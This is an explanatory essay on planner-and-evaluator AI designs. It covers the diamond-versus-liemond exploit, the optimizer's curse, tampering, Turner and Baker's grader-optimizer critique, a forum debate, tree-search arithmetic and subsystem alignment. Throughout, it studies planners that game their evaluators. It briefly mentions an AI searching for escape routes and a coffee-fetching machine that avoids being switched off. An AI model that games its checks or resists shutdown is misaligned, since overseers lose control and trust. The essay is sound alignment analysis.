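# Which part of a planner-and-evaluator system is the agent

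## How a planner can find a plan that fools its own evaluator

Many decision-making systems have a plan generator, which proposes courses of action, and an evaluator, which scores each proposal. The system carries out the proposal with the highest score. A chess program works roughly like this when it lists possible lines of play and rates the positions they lead to. So does a company whose analysts list investments and estimate what each would earn. On some accounts of the mind, a person deciding how to spend a Saturday does it too.

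The evaluator's scores are estimates, and sometimes the generator finds a plan that scores high only because the evaluator is wrong about it. Such a plan is an *exploit*. People who study these systems agree that exploits happen but disagree about whether to describe them as a single agent acting on the values it happens to have, a conflict between two parts in which the generator has beaten the evaluator, or an agent that wanted something else being misled by its own tool. The choice seems to affect whether the agent counts as having made a mistake, since it has made one if it was misled but not if it acted on its values.

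Write $P$ for the set of plans that the generator proposes and $E(p)$ for the score that the evaluator gives to plan $p$. The system carries out

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p \in P} E(p),$$

which is the plan in $P$ with the highest score. Write $V(p)$ for the plan's true worth, the quantity that the designers wanted the score to track. The system has no direct access to $V$ and has to go by $E$, so what it does depends on which plans are in $P$ and on the size of the error, $E(p) - V(p)$, for each of them.

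A crude generator draws action sequences at random without using the scores, while a clever one uses the scores of earlier proposals to decide where to look next. For instance, some game-playing systems use one neural network to suggest promising moves, a second to predict what would follow and a third to rate the predicted result, and they search deeper where the ratings are high.

On a minimal working definition, an agent is something that picks among options according to what it expects them to bring about, and would pick differently if it expected different results. A generator that produces random plans fails this test, but one that steers toward high scores arguably passes. The generator and evaluator together also pass, as do the engineers who built them, so the definition doesn't settle which of these candidates to credit with the choice.

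The question took its present form in November 2022, when Alex Turner and Garrett Baker published an essay on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. They criticized a common design in which engineers train an "actor" to propose plans that a "grader" will rate highly, and rely on the grader to ensure that highly rated plans are good. Turner and Baker argued that even if this training succeeded completely, the actor would be aiming at high grades, and a misleading plan that earns a high grade serves that aim as well as an honest one. Turner calls an agent with this main aim a *grader-optimizer*. An agent can use a grader without being a grader-optimizer. Someone who thinks of five outings with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but getting a high rating from it is not his main aim. Some readers soon described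 the planning part of the design as an adversary that the evaluator has to withstand, while others replied that it is not an agent but something the rest of the agent uses.

### The diamond example

Suppose engineers build a system to make diamonds. Its evaluator forecasts what a plan would produce and counts the diamonds in the forecast. It also counts *liemonds*, imaginary objects that it cannot tell from diamonds. Liemonds cost far less to make and are worth nothing to the engineers. The generator can propose three plans.

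| Plan | What it would produce | Score | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 diamonds | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 diamonds | 9 | −1 |
| 3 | 100 liemonds, no diamonds | 100 | +100 |

In a narrow search, the generator proposes only plans 1 and 2. The system picks plan 2 and ends up with ten diamonds, the best result available. The evaluator is off by one diamond here, but the error doesn't change the choice because plan 2 still ranks above plan 1. When the search widens to include plan 3, the system picks that instead and ends up with no diamonds. The evaluator has the same flaw in both searches, but the flaw affects the outcome only when the generator proposes a plan that triggers it.

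Adding a bad option does no harm if the chooser can recognize it as bad and turn it down. The diamond system can't tell that the liemond plan is bad, so offering it that plan leaves its engineers with ten fewer diamonds.

The planner favors liemonds largely because they are cheap. If a liemond cost as much as a diamond, the same budget would buy about ten of either, and a system that confused the two would have no reason to favor the fakes, though it might make some of each. At a tenth of the price, the budget buys a hundred liemonds, so a confusion that would otherwise be harmless leads the evaluator to give the liemond plan the highest score.

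It also matters whether the evaluator's mistake is in forecasting or in counting, because carrying out the plan can reveal a bad forecast but may not reveal a bad count. If the evaluator wrongly expects diamonds from an empty mine, the system can discover the error by digging. With plan 3, the liemond plan, the evaluator correctly forecasts the hundred objects the plan would produce but miscounts them as diamonds. After carrying out the plan, the system would inspect the heap, make the same counting mistake and conclude that its forecast was right.

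### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the plan with the highest score will tend to pick one whose score is too high, even when the evaluator has no particular flaw and errs only at random. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who takes estimates at face value and chooses the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favors options whose value was overestimated.

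Let $b$ be the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan $p^*$ has the top score, so $E(p^*)$ is at least $E(b)$. Because the estimates are unbiased, $E(b)$ equals $V(b)$ on average, and $V(b)$ is at least $V(p^*)$ because $b$ is the best plan. So the chosen plan's score is, on average, at least as high as its true worth. The two averages are equal only if the truly best plan always gets the top score, which rarely happens when the estimates are noisy.

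How large the gap is depends on how many options are in the running. The simplest case to calculate is one where every option is worth exactly the same and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution, the bell curve. The winner's score then exceeds its worth by the largest of the errors. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that explains the result for general readers, gives an average excess of about 0.85 standard deviations for 3 options and about 2 for 30. For larger numbers there is a convenient formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, who put the expected largest of $n$ draws at about

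$$(0.2069 \,\ln \ln n + 0.942)^4$$

standard deviations, for any $n$ from 2 to 100 million. With 10 options this comes to about 1.5, and with a million to about 4.9.

The curse grows slowly as the search widens. Comparing a hundred thousand times as many options roughly triples the overrating. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing the expected maximum, gives a value of about 6.4 standard deviations for ten billion draws. It also gives an upper bound of $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ for $n$ draws. These figures assume independent errors. If similar plans have similar errors, a million plans behave like a smaller number of independent draws.

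They also assume that the options are equally good, which is the worst case. When one option is much better than the rest, it usually gets the highest score even without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler simulated this too, and their 2007 correction to the paper reports that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, though more slowly than they first calculated.

Choosing an overrated option leads to disappointment, but it does no other harm if all the options are worth the same. When some estimates are much noisier than others, the decision maker can end up with a worse option. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, which is almost exact. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but rolls of large dice have shifted their labels, which range from 36 to 60. Anyone who goes by the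 labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins, about five fewer than the accurately labeled box holds.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a statement of how good such options usually are. This moves high scores down toward the usual range, and moves noisier scores further. With a sensible prior, the box marked 60 ends up with a lower estimate than the reliable box marked 50.

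### When one flaw outweighs the noise

The liemond plan's error is too large to be ordinary noise. Suppose the diamond evaluator's ordinary errors have a standard deviation of one diamond. A search through a million equally good plans would then overrate its winner by about five diamonds. For a search through $n$ plans, the expected error is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which doesn't reach 100 until $n$ reaches $e^{5000}$, or more than $10^{2171}$ plans. Plan 3 has an error of that size because the evaluator is consistently wrong about a whole class of objects, and a plan can include as many of them as the budget allows.

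Widening the search also affects flaws differently from noise. Suppose one plan in 100,000 uses liemonds and the generator draws plans at random. A search of ten plans has about a one in 10,000 chance of including a liemond plan. A search of a million plans will include ten on average, with about a one in 22,000 chance of including none. Noise makes the winner slightly more overrated each time the search widens, whereas the chance of including a plan that exploits a rare flaw rises from negligible to near certain. A generator that learns from the scores may need far fewer tries, because a plan that happens to include a few liemonds scores well and leads the generator to try plans with more.

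The Bayesian remedy is of limited help because, when every score is equally noisy, it shrinks the gaps between scores without changing their order. Suppose the engineers' prior is that diamond plans are worth about 8, with a standard deviation of 2, and they still assume the evaluator's errors have a standard deviation of 1. The standard formula for combining two normal distributions keeps four fifths of each score's distance from 8. Plan 1 stays at 8, plan 2 drops from 9 to 8.8, and plan 3 drops from 100 to 81.6, which is still the highest score.

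A prior that allowed for hidden flaws would do better. On the same assumptions, a genuine score of 100 would be about 41 standard deviations above the average, so engineers who had given a hidden flaw even a tiny probability would conclude that there was one. But a liemond plan that scored only 12 would not look suspicious and would still beat plan 2. Turner and Baker make a more general objection to the remedy, which is that the prior and the error estimates have to be right as well, and a search over a very wide space of plans will tend to find cases where they are wrong.

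Another response is to stop choosing the highest-rated plan. Some researchers suggest quantilizing, which means drawing a plan at random from, say, the top 1% of those a trusted source would propose. If one in 100,000 of that source's plans is a liemond plan, the chance of drawing one is at most one in a thousand, even if every liemond plan lands in the top 1%. This is safer, but it gives up some of the benefit of searching widely. Turner and Baker also ask where the trusted source would come from, and whether the top 1% of its plans would include many that produce a lot of real diamonds.

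Wide search can't fool an evaluator that gives a score of 1 to a single exact sequence of movements and 0 to everything else. But the builders of such an evaluator must already know the plan they want, and they usually build a planner because they don't. Turner's claim covers the useful cases, where the system has to find a plan that nobody could have written down in advance. He and Baker also deny that the problem is limited to complicated goals such as human welfare. For example, an evaluator that counts the diamonds that exist a hundred years from now might favor a plan that gathers a huge number for that one moment and keeps none afterward.

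### Exploits and tampering

An exploit is easy to confuse with the more familiar worry that a system will interfere with the machinery that evaluates it. A fourth plan in the example could be to break into the computer that runs the evaluator and overwrite the stored score with a million. The evaluator forecasts that this plan would produce no diamonds or liemonds and gives it 0, so the system doesn't choose it. The current evaluator scores the forecast, so the score the computer would display after the break-in doesn't count.

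A different design would choose the break-in. If engineers put a counter in a box and train a system to predict the counter's future reading and make it as high as possible, overwriting the counter is an excellent plan. A known way to prevent this kind of tampering is to apply the evaluator directly to forecasts, as the diamond system does. This does not prevent liemonds, because Plan 3 leaves the evaluator's hardware and code alone and scores high when the evaluator runs exactly as its engineers wrote it.

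A planner can exploit an evaluator that does not physically exist. Turner's example is a system that scores plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them after some thought. Einstein is dead, so nobody can tamper with him, but there could still be plans that he would have rated far too highly.

The distinction between tampering and exploits blurs when the evaluator is a person, or a simulation of one, because reading a plan can change the reader. Turner and Baker imagine a panel of people who spend thousands of years considering how many diamonds a plan would yield. One plan contains a long list of commands that disorders their minds so badly that they stop early and write down an enormous number. This is still an exploit, although it looks like tampering, because it works through the input the panel has to read and happens before anyone carries out the plan.

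### Where the agent might begin and end

Deciding which part of the system is the agent means drawing a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. The narrowest boundary contains only the generator. The evaluator is then part of the generator's environment, and plan 3 is a success for the generator because it fools the evaluator. This boundary makes more sense for a generator that uses the scores to guide its search than for one that draws plans at random. It also underlies the complaint that the design breaks the non-adversarial principle, a rule against building computations that work against their own builders.

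A wider boundary includes both the generator and the evaluator. If nothing else in the system affects what it wants, then $E$ is the only statement of its aims. $E$ does not distinguish diamonds from liemonds, so by that measure plan 3 is the best plan. But a system may have other parts, such as one that decides when to plan, how widely to search and whether to trust the result. If that part is directed at diamonds, the generator and the evaluator look like its tools, and one of them has failed. Turner and Baker's parable of two children, one who cares about his mother's good opinion and one who cares about working hard, depends on this difference.

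The widest boundary also includes the engineers, who wanted diamonds and wrote $E$ to get them. If we draw the boundary there, the agent is a group of people and machines that has spent its own budget on a hundred worthless objects.

Where we draw the line around the agent affects the answers to two questions, though the code and the heap of liemonds stay the same. The first is which of the candidate agents chose the liemond plan. The second is whether anything failed, which depends on both the agent and the standard we use: the score, the diamonds, or what the system itself would approve of once it understood how it had come to choose. Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the other. For example, someone could hold that the generator and the evaluator acted as a single agent and didn't fail by that agent's own standard, but that the engineers failed when they wrote $E$.

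## The view that the whole system is one agent getting what it wants

One view treats the generator and the evaluator as a single agent whose values are the evaluator's ratings. On this view, the diamond system wants whatever its evaluator counts, not diamonds in particular, so it has done well with the liemond plan even though the engineers have wasted their budget.

The argument starts from what it takes to have a preference. To say that an agent prefers one plan to another, we need something in the agent that ranks the first above the second and leads it to choose accordingly. In the diamond system the evaluator does this and nothing else does, so if the system prefers anything, its preferences are

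$$p \succ q \iff E(p) > E(q),$$

where $p \succ q$ means that the system prefers plan $p$ to plan $q$. The system carries out the plan with the highest score, so there is no proposed plan that it would rather have carried out. The top-scoring plan is its best plan by definition. The "error" in the liemond score is the gap between $E$ and $V$, and $V$ belongs to the engineers.

Taken literally, this definition also counts digging in an empty mine as a success if the evaluator wrongly forecasts diamonds there. A more careful version splits the evaluator into a forecast and a rating. Let $F(p)$ be the outcome that it forecasts for plan $p$, and let $U$ be the rating that it gives to an outcome, so that $E(p) = U(F(p))$. The agent's values are then $U$ alone, so it can't be wrong about what is worth having, though it can be wrong about what will happen. A system that digs in the empty mine has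 made a mistake by its own measure, because it expected an outcome that $U$ rates highly and got one that $U$ rates at zero. The liemond plan involved no such mistake, because the forecast was right.

### An exchange about adversarial inputs

A version of this view came up in 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI alignment. A user asked, *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* An evaluator is adversarially robust if it withstands adversarial inputs, which are inputs that can make an evaluator err badly. The user couldn't see where such inputs would come from if nobody was attacking the system. One commenter answered that the agent's own planning would produce them.

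A critic disagreed, and the two argued about diamonds and liemonds. The commenter said the inputs are adversarial only from the standpoint of the people who trained the agent, and that "they're perfectly fine from the agent's perspective." The critic suspected that they really disagreed about whether an agent's value function, the part that rates outcomes, is the same as its true values.

To narrow the dispute, the commenter described an agent that has a value function and a model of the world, samples possible courses of action, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The critic was willing to say that this agent optimizes for its value function, as long as the design also included some way of proposing actions. But the critic expected capable agents to choose their goals and planning methods in other ways. The two therefore came close to agreeing about simple systems, which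 include the diamond system.

The commenter also proposed a design in which the generator and the evaluator are hard to tell apart. The agent samples a possible history of the world, including its own action, and then takes that action. It samples each history $h$ with probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}},$$

where $U(h)$ is the rating of the history and the sum runs over all the histories it could sample. The number $T$ controls how strongly the agent favors high ratings, and a smaller $T$ favors them more. Suppose that the only possible histories are the ones the three diamond plans would lead to, with forecasts that match the scores of 8, 9 and 100. If $T$ is 10, the three numerators are about 2.2, 2.5 and 22,026, and the agent picks liemonds 99.98% of the time.

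In this system, the ratings already determine how often each history comes up, so nothing proposes a plan and then submits it for scoring. We could call the sampling procedure a generator, but it would contain the evaluator, which makes it awkward to say that one has beaten the other. The critic thought that no real agent could weigh every possible history in this way. The commenter replied that approximations could work in some cases.

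### Counterfeit money

The commenter argued that an agent whose values are its evaluator's ratings would not be happy with just any trick that produced a high rating, and gave the example of an agent that wants a million dollars.

The agent could tamper with its own mind, or feed itself false sensory data, so that it later believed it had the money. But when it considers this plan, its world model correctly predicts that it would have no money and only believe that it did. Its current evaluator rates that future as bad, so the agent rejects the plan, just as the diamond system rejects the break-in.

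Alternatively, the agent could print a million counterfeit dollars. Suppose that, because of inaccurate training, its evaluator rates counterfeit money at least as highly as real money. The world model again predicts the future correctly, including that the bills will be fake, and this time the present evaluator approves. The commenter concluded that the agent would be satisfied with its clever way of getting what it values. The people who wanted real dollars would be unhappy, but the commenter considered that their problem rather than the agent's.

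The one-agent view therefore judges a plan's success by whether the agent's current evaluator would approve of what the plan will actually bring about. This test is stricter than requiring a high number, and it rules out self-deception but not counterfeiting.

The critic found the second agent odd. To print counterfeit money, it has to know how that differs from earning real money, since the two take different steps. Yet its evaluator is supposed to be unable to tell the two apart. The commenter answered that a value function only has to return large or small numbers, and doesn't need to know anything. Another answer is that an agent can know about a difference without caring about it. A jeweler may know which of her stones came from a laboratory and which from a mine, and like them equally. If the agent is indifferent in this way, it isn't confused.

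### Uploaded minds

As a human parallel, the commenter describes a person who highly values saving lives. This person imagines copying people into a pleasant computer simulation where they can do things together, and decides that the people in it would count as alive. To this person, helping others freeze their heads for later uploading then looks like an excellent way to save lives.

In evolutionary terms, this might count as a hack, because natural selection favored concern for others among creatures with genes, and the uploaded people have none. Everyone the person has ever cared about also had a body. But the person knows all this and doesn't feel mistaken. The commenter brought up the case to show that an intelligent agent could think of a plan far outside its past experience. The case also supports the one-agent view, because it shows that a value can extend well beyond the cases that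 produced it without its holder having made a mistake.

How far the parallel goes depends on what the person cares about. If they care about conscious company and activity, and uploaded people have both, the lack of genes doesn't matter. But if the simulation produces lifelike conversation with nobody there to experience it, the person would probably say that the plan had saved no one, even if it had seemed excellent. The diamond system cannot reconsider its plan in this way, even after it inspects its heap.

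### Revealed preference

Economists have long had a way to infer an agent's preferences from its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, with no reference to mental states. In the simplest version of this approach, called *revealed preference*, an option $x$ is at least as good as $y$ for an agent if the agent ever chooses $x$ from a set that also contains $y$, and strictly better if the agent never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. Laffont's *Revelation of Preferences* (2018) applies the idea to shoppers and states that a rational consumer must value any cheaper basket of goods less than the one he chose.

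The diamond system picked plan 2 over plan 1 in the narrow search and plan 3 over both in the wide search. By Samuelson's standard, it prefers ten diamonds to eight and liemonds to ten diamonds.

These choices also pass a standard test of rationality, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, an agent that chooses $x$ when $y$ is available can't choose $y$ and reject $x$ on another occasion when both are available. A system that always maximizes the same score can't break this rule, because choosing $x$ over $y$ means that $x$ scores at least as high, and $y$ can never score higher on another occasion. This holds whatever the score measures, so checking for inconsistent choices would not distinguish a flawed evaluator from an accurate one.

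People can fail the same test without making a mistake. The encyclopedia describes a dinner guest, Erna, who politely declines the last apple in the basket, even though the alternative is no dessert. If there had been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choices are inconsistent by the usual axioms, under which adding the orange shouldn't affect her choice between an apple and nothing. But they are sensible, because with the orange there, taking the apple no longer deprives anyone of the last piece of fruit. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* uses a similar example from the economist and traces the problem to a definition of consistency that ignores motives. The diamond system's choices are consistent, but we can't tell from that whether they are sensible.

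Revealed preference also depends on which options we count as available, which makes it fit the one-agent view less well than it first seems to. In the calculation above, the available options were the plans that the generator proposed. But if the generator is part of the agent, its proposals are part of the agent's thinking, and the liemond plan was physically possible during the narrow search too. If we count every possible plan as available, the system chose diamonds over liemonds one time and liemonds over diamonds the other, from the same set of options, which violates the weak axiom. A defender can reasonably reply that the agent hadn't thought of liemonds the first time, but this explains the choice by what went on inside the agent, which Samuelson wanted to avoid.

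The defender might do better to give up that restriction. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) defend mentalism, the view that preferences are real phenomena that, like electrons, we can't observe directly. They contrast it with behaviourism, on which preferences only redescribe behavior. Some mentalists hold that machines have no states of mind and so no preferences, in which case the diamond system neither gets what it wants nor fails to. Functionalists take a position between behaviourism and mentalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they identify preferences by the role they play, for instance in evaluating options and motivating actions, and some of them apply this to machines.

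Functionalism suits the one-agent view because the evaluator plays the role that functionalism assigns to preferences. Functionalism also avoids an objection that Sen made to revealed preference. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* explains that "revealing" a preference assumes an inner state behind the behavior, which the behavior may misrepresent. For example, someone who wants to hide his preferences will make misleading choices. In the diamond system, we can inspect the evaluator directly instead of guessing from behavior.

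### Whether such an agent can be wrong about its values

The one-agent view allows an agent to make false forecasts but seems to leave no room for it to be wrong about what it values. Sen raised a related worry about economic theory in a 1977 passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He observed that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. Sen wrote that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if he had no use for these distinctions.

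The one-agent view requires the same of $E$. $E$ certainly describes what the diamond system chooses. Whether it also describes what would be good for the system, or what the system thinks it ought to do, is a separate question. Because the diamond system is Sen's fool by construction, a defender can answer that nothing else in it represents its welfare or its duties, so $E$ can't misrepresent them. That answer isn't available for a person, or for a machine with other parts that bear on what it wants.

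A second difficulty is that the view is true by definition. *Rational fools*, a summary of Sen's argument, uses the term "definitional egoism" for the assumption that people maximize their own utility except when they are inconsistent. No consistent choice could count against that assumption, and similarly, no plan that an evaluator ranks first could count as a failure of values. If a hardware fault multiplied every rating of blue diamonds by ten, the system would by definition value blue diamonds ten times as much. A defender could require values to be stable, which would exclude a passing glitch, but a permanent fault would still count as a change in values.

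People don't usually treat their own ratings this way. Another answer in the LessWrong discussion points out that humans get by without perfectly robust values because they don't go looking for extreme upward errors in their own thinking. In its example, a genie supplies a 30,000-word book, perfectly optimized to convince its reader that it contains the solution to AI alignment. Most people would doubt that the book contained the solution even though they knew that reading it would persuade them, so they would be treating their own high rating as a likely mistake.

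The defender can put the genie's book in the same category as the empty mine. The reader ends up with a false belief about what the book contains, but values a real solution as much as ever. This reply works as long as we can separate forecasts from ratings. In many systems, the evaluator is a single trained network that takes a plan and outputs a number. If it gives the liemond plan a score of 100, two explanations fit equally well. The system may value only diamonds and wrongly forecast a hundred of them, or it may correctly forecast liemonds and value those too. The score doesn't show whether the system has failed by its own measure, as the first explanation implies, or succeeded, as the second does. We would have to look inside the network, or watch how the system reacted to the finished heap, to find out which explanation was right.

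### Trying to break alignment

The commenter who called adversarial inputs fine from the agent's perspective had opened the exchange with what looks like the opposite claim. Someone had asked, in effect, where to find the malicious ghost that works against a system's safety, and the commenter answered that the planning module "will try to break alignment." That seems to imply that the agent has an enemy inside it.

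The two statements are compatible if they use different standards. Alignment depends on whether a system does what its designers intended, so a plan can break alignment while giving the agent exactly what it values. Another participant in the discussion compared this to a tabletop role-playing game. The person running the game has planned epic battles, but the players notice that under the homemade rules, bread, garlic and a healing potion combine into enormous explosions that kill every enemy. The players ruin the plan because they are trying to win, not because they are hostile to the person who made it.

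The word "try" still overstates the case. A planner that searches for high scores doesn't need to distinguish the erroneous ones from the accurate ones, and in the simplest design it can't. Some of the ways it finds to raise the score happen to defeat the designers' purpose. This reading fits the commenter's later explanation that "planning module" meant a procedure that calls on the agent's action network, world model and value network, which were all the networks in their example. Since that module contains nearly the whole agent and pursues the same score, it can hardly be the agent's opponent.

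Patches, as the commenter called them, are a harder problem for the view. Suppose training leaves the flaw in the evaluator but teaches the planner never to consider liemond plans. The evaluator still rates liemonds as highly as ever, yet the system reliably makes diamonds. The commenter accepted that the information that diamonds are better must then be stored somewhere in the agent, even if it isn't in the value function. They doubted that patches would last, because a new environment might allow a new type of liemond that the planner had never learned to avoid.

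While the patches hold, however, the evaluator's ratings are a poor guide to what the system pursues. The planner's tendencies also affect what the system produces, and on the one-agent view they are as much a part of the agent as the evaluator is. Someone could therefore accept that the whole system is one agent and still deny that the evaluator alone determines its values.

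## The view that planner and evaluator are two parts in conflict

Engineers who train a planner never to consider liemond plans are protecting the evaluator from the planner. On a second view, the planner and the evaluator have opposed interests throughout the design, and an exploit is a win for the planner at the evaluator's expense.

The two parts' interests diverge over the error in a plan's score, $\varepsilon(p) = E(p) - V(p)$. The engineers reward the generator for high scores, so a positive error earns it as much reward as real diamonds. They judge the evaluator by how close its errors are to zero. In the diamond example, plans with higher scores have larger errors, so ranking the three plans by accuracy reverses their ranking by score.

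The generator and evaluator are only partly in conflict. If the generator found a mine that would yield 200 diamonds, and the evaluator correctly scored it at 200, both would have done well. They conflict only over errors in the evaluator's scoring, but liemonds are so easy to produce that the generator's largest available gains come from those errors.

Each side's efforts also create work for the other. Turner and Baker consider a proposal to make the actor and the grader more capable together, so that the current grader can always withstand the current actor. Checking a plan is usually easier than inventing one, which makes the proposal sound feasible, but they argue that this advantage disappears when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to get past it. They doubt that a human-level grader could withstand a human-level actor that wanted only a high mark, and they see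 no reason why the contest would become fairer as both improved.

One way to strengthen an evaluator is adversarial training, or training it on inputs that fool it. A participant in *Ironing out the squiggles*, an online discussion of adversarial training, points out that the method needs a model of the attacks an adversary can make, which is hard to supply when the adversary is a planner more intelligent than its builders.

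The research organization FAR.AI uses a similar two-party framing in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It considers proposals in which a "helper" system helps align a main system, and rates the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. By these ratings, which FAR.AI calls subjective, all the proposals carry some risk of exploitation and many carry a high risk.

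### Where a tree search picks up errors

The commenter who wrote in 2023 that the planning module "will try to break alignment" had in mind a design with three networks, similar to some game-playing systems. The commenter called these the action network, the world model and the value network. Monte Carlo tree search uses all three to choose an action.

The action network generates candidate moves from the current state, and the world model predicts their results. Repeating these steps from each predicted state builds a tree of possible futures. The value network rates the states in the tree and may overrate some of them, but selection for errors starts only when the search compares the ratings to decide which branches to explore further and which action to choose. Each comparison uses $V + \varepsilon$, and the search can't separate the error from the rest of the rating.

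A common rule for choosing which branch to explore, in simplified form, is to take the branch $a$ with the largest value of

$$Q(a) + P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}.$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average rating found in that branch so far, or zero if the search hasn't visited it. $P(a)$ is the weight that the action network gives to the move, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to the branch, and $N$ is the total number of visits to all branches.

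Suppose there are two branches, mining and liemonds. The action network was trained in mines, so it gives mining a weight of 0.99 and liemonds 0.01. Each visit to the mining branch returns a rating of 0.09, and each visit to the liemond branch returns 1 (their scores, 9 and 100, divided by 100). The search's first 238 visits go to mining. The 239th goes to liemonds, and the high rating then keeps the search there for about 48,000 visits before it returns to mining.

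The action network's preference for mining therefore delays the exploit but doesn't prevent it. The critic in the 2023 discussion argued that a planner trained on honest plans would mostly propose honest plans. A search that stopped after 200 visits would support that claim, but a longer search needs to visit the liemond branch only once to find the exploit.

The action network can also learn the evaluator's errors during training. In the commenter's example, the value network overrates blue diamonds, so training pushes the action network harder toward actions that obtain them. If the system were then put in a room with a bucket of blue paint, it might start painting its diamonds.

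Human feedback could correct this, but the commenter doubted that the correction would reach the right network. Suppose the action network finds a flaw in the value network every 100 training steps, and human labels take 50 steps to fix each one. The labels fix the value network, but nothing penalizes the action network's habit of trying strange tricks, and the next successful trick reinforces it. The critic replied that actually making diamonds is steadily reinforced throughout, so the habit would lose influence by comparison. The numbers are guesses, and who is right depends on how the engineers route the feedback. The commenter suggested also penalizing the action network whenever people reject an outcome that the value network rated highly, but expected this to discourage useful exploration.

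### The non-adversarial principle

Turner and Baker conclude that engineers shouldn't set up this contest at all. They quote a design rule from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, that appears in *Non-adversarial principle*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in the field. The rule is that engineers should design an advanced AI so that it and its human operators never come into conflict.

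The argument for the rule starts from the builders' responsibility for everything that happens inside the computer, since it all follows from code they chose to run. If some of that code searches for ways to hurt them, they have made a mistake even if the search finds nothing, because it at least wastes computing power. A toaster with one part to heat the bread and another to cool it would have the same flaw.

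Arbital allows defenses as a fallback. A nuclear plant has a containment shell, but its operators still try to prevent meltdowns. Likewise, engineers may keep an AI off the internet, but they should first try to build one that wouldn't do anything there if it got access. Otherwise they are relying on the AI's search for escape routes to fail, and that search may cover routes they never imagined.

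The original rule concerns conflict between people and a machine. Turner and Baker apply it to two parts of one machine: an actor that looks for plans that will fool the grader, and a grader that tries not to be fooled. The toaster comparison fits this case imperfectly, because the heater and the refrigerator undo each other's work, whereas the generator and the evaluator together found ten real diamonds in the narrow search. Many toasters also have a thermostat that cuts off the heat, which is good design. But a heating element doesn't look for ways to keep the thermostat cool, so the objection to the planner depends on whether it looks for ways to fool the evaluator.

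The rule is also hard to obey, as Arbital acknowledges. Many searches that people want to run contain smaller searches that they don't want. A machine that searches broadly for ways to fetch coffee will, if it is intelligent enough, also search for ways to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Similarly, if the evaluator counts liemonds as diamonds, a search for plans that produce diamonds is also a search for plans that produce liemonds.

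### Why designers end up with parts at odds

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant give a more general account of how such conflicts arise. They study agents that are part of the world they act in and are made of smaller parts. One chapter covers *subsystem alignment*, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. They give three reasons why someone might build an agent whose parts conflict.

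The first is subgoals. A hard task may be manageable only in pieces, but a part that handles one piece can neglect the rest. A house-building agent shouldn't contain a part that cares only about stairs. *Managed vs unmanaged agency* describes a similar case, in which an agent that wants caffeine starts a subprocess to get coffee. If the coffee machine breaks and the agent settles for tea, the subprocess should stop rather than keep pushing for a walk to the coffee shop.

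The second reason is pointers, by which Demski and Garrabrant mean indirect references to the agent's overall goal. A part has to be simpler than the whole, so it can't contain the entire goal, and its instructions have to refer to the goal through a substitute, such as another part's estimate of success. Demski and Garrabrant ask how to tell a part to do a task without in effect telling it to convince the rest of the system that it is doing the task. The diamond generator has this problem because it receives only a number from the evaluator.

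The third reason is search. When designers can't work out a solution, they may have a program search a large space of possible solutions for one that performs well. What it finds may itself be an optimizer with a different objective. A search for something that makes pizza could turn up a system whose objective is to knead dough, because kneading usually helps make pizza. Researchers call such a system a *mesa-optimizer*. Designers can then get the objective wrong in two places, first in the criterion they set for the search and again in what the resulting system pursues.

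To illustrate the danger, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with one part that wants accurate beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may decide to fool it. They recommend designs that don't depend on the parts being equally powerful. In generative adversarial networks, where engineers deliberately train two networks against each other, training can fail when one network gets so strong that the other has nothing useful to learn from.

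They also call it unrealistic to treat the parts of this sketch as separate agents with their own goals. Readers of Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), an earlier version of the chapter, made the same objection. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that a part can pursue a subgoal for a limited time or with a limited range of actions. When he writes a post, he aims to write a good one and rarely thinks about his wider goals, but he doesn't polish every sentence endlessly. Garrabrant told another reader that he expected a badly built system to go off in some random direction. He thought it much less likely that a part the programmers had installed would gain too much power and then pursue exactly the goal they had given it.

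Another commenter argued that a part can do little harm if its output is narrow enough. One of his programs chose which items to show a user, and he thought little could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced it. Limiting the diamond generator to a short list of mining plans would be safe for the same reason, but it then couldn't output any good plan its engineers had left off the list.

Defending a system against its own parts may also take a lot of resources. *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, a post about subagents whose goals have drifted from those of the agent they serve, compares the problem to security in human society. Suppose the world spends 10% more to guard against nations, each nation spends 10% more to guard against its cities, and so on down to the parts of cells. If the increases compound, ten levels multiply total spending by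 about 2.6. A skeptic points out in reply that the brain's visual system never seems to attempt a takeover, and suggests that a well-built mind may not produce dangerous subagents.

### Two agents and one company

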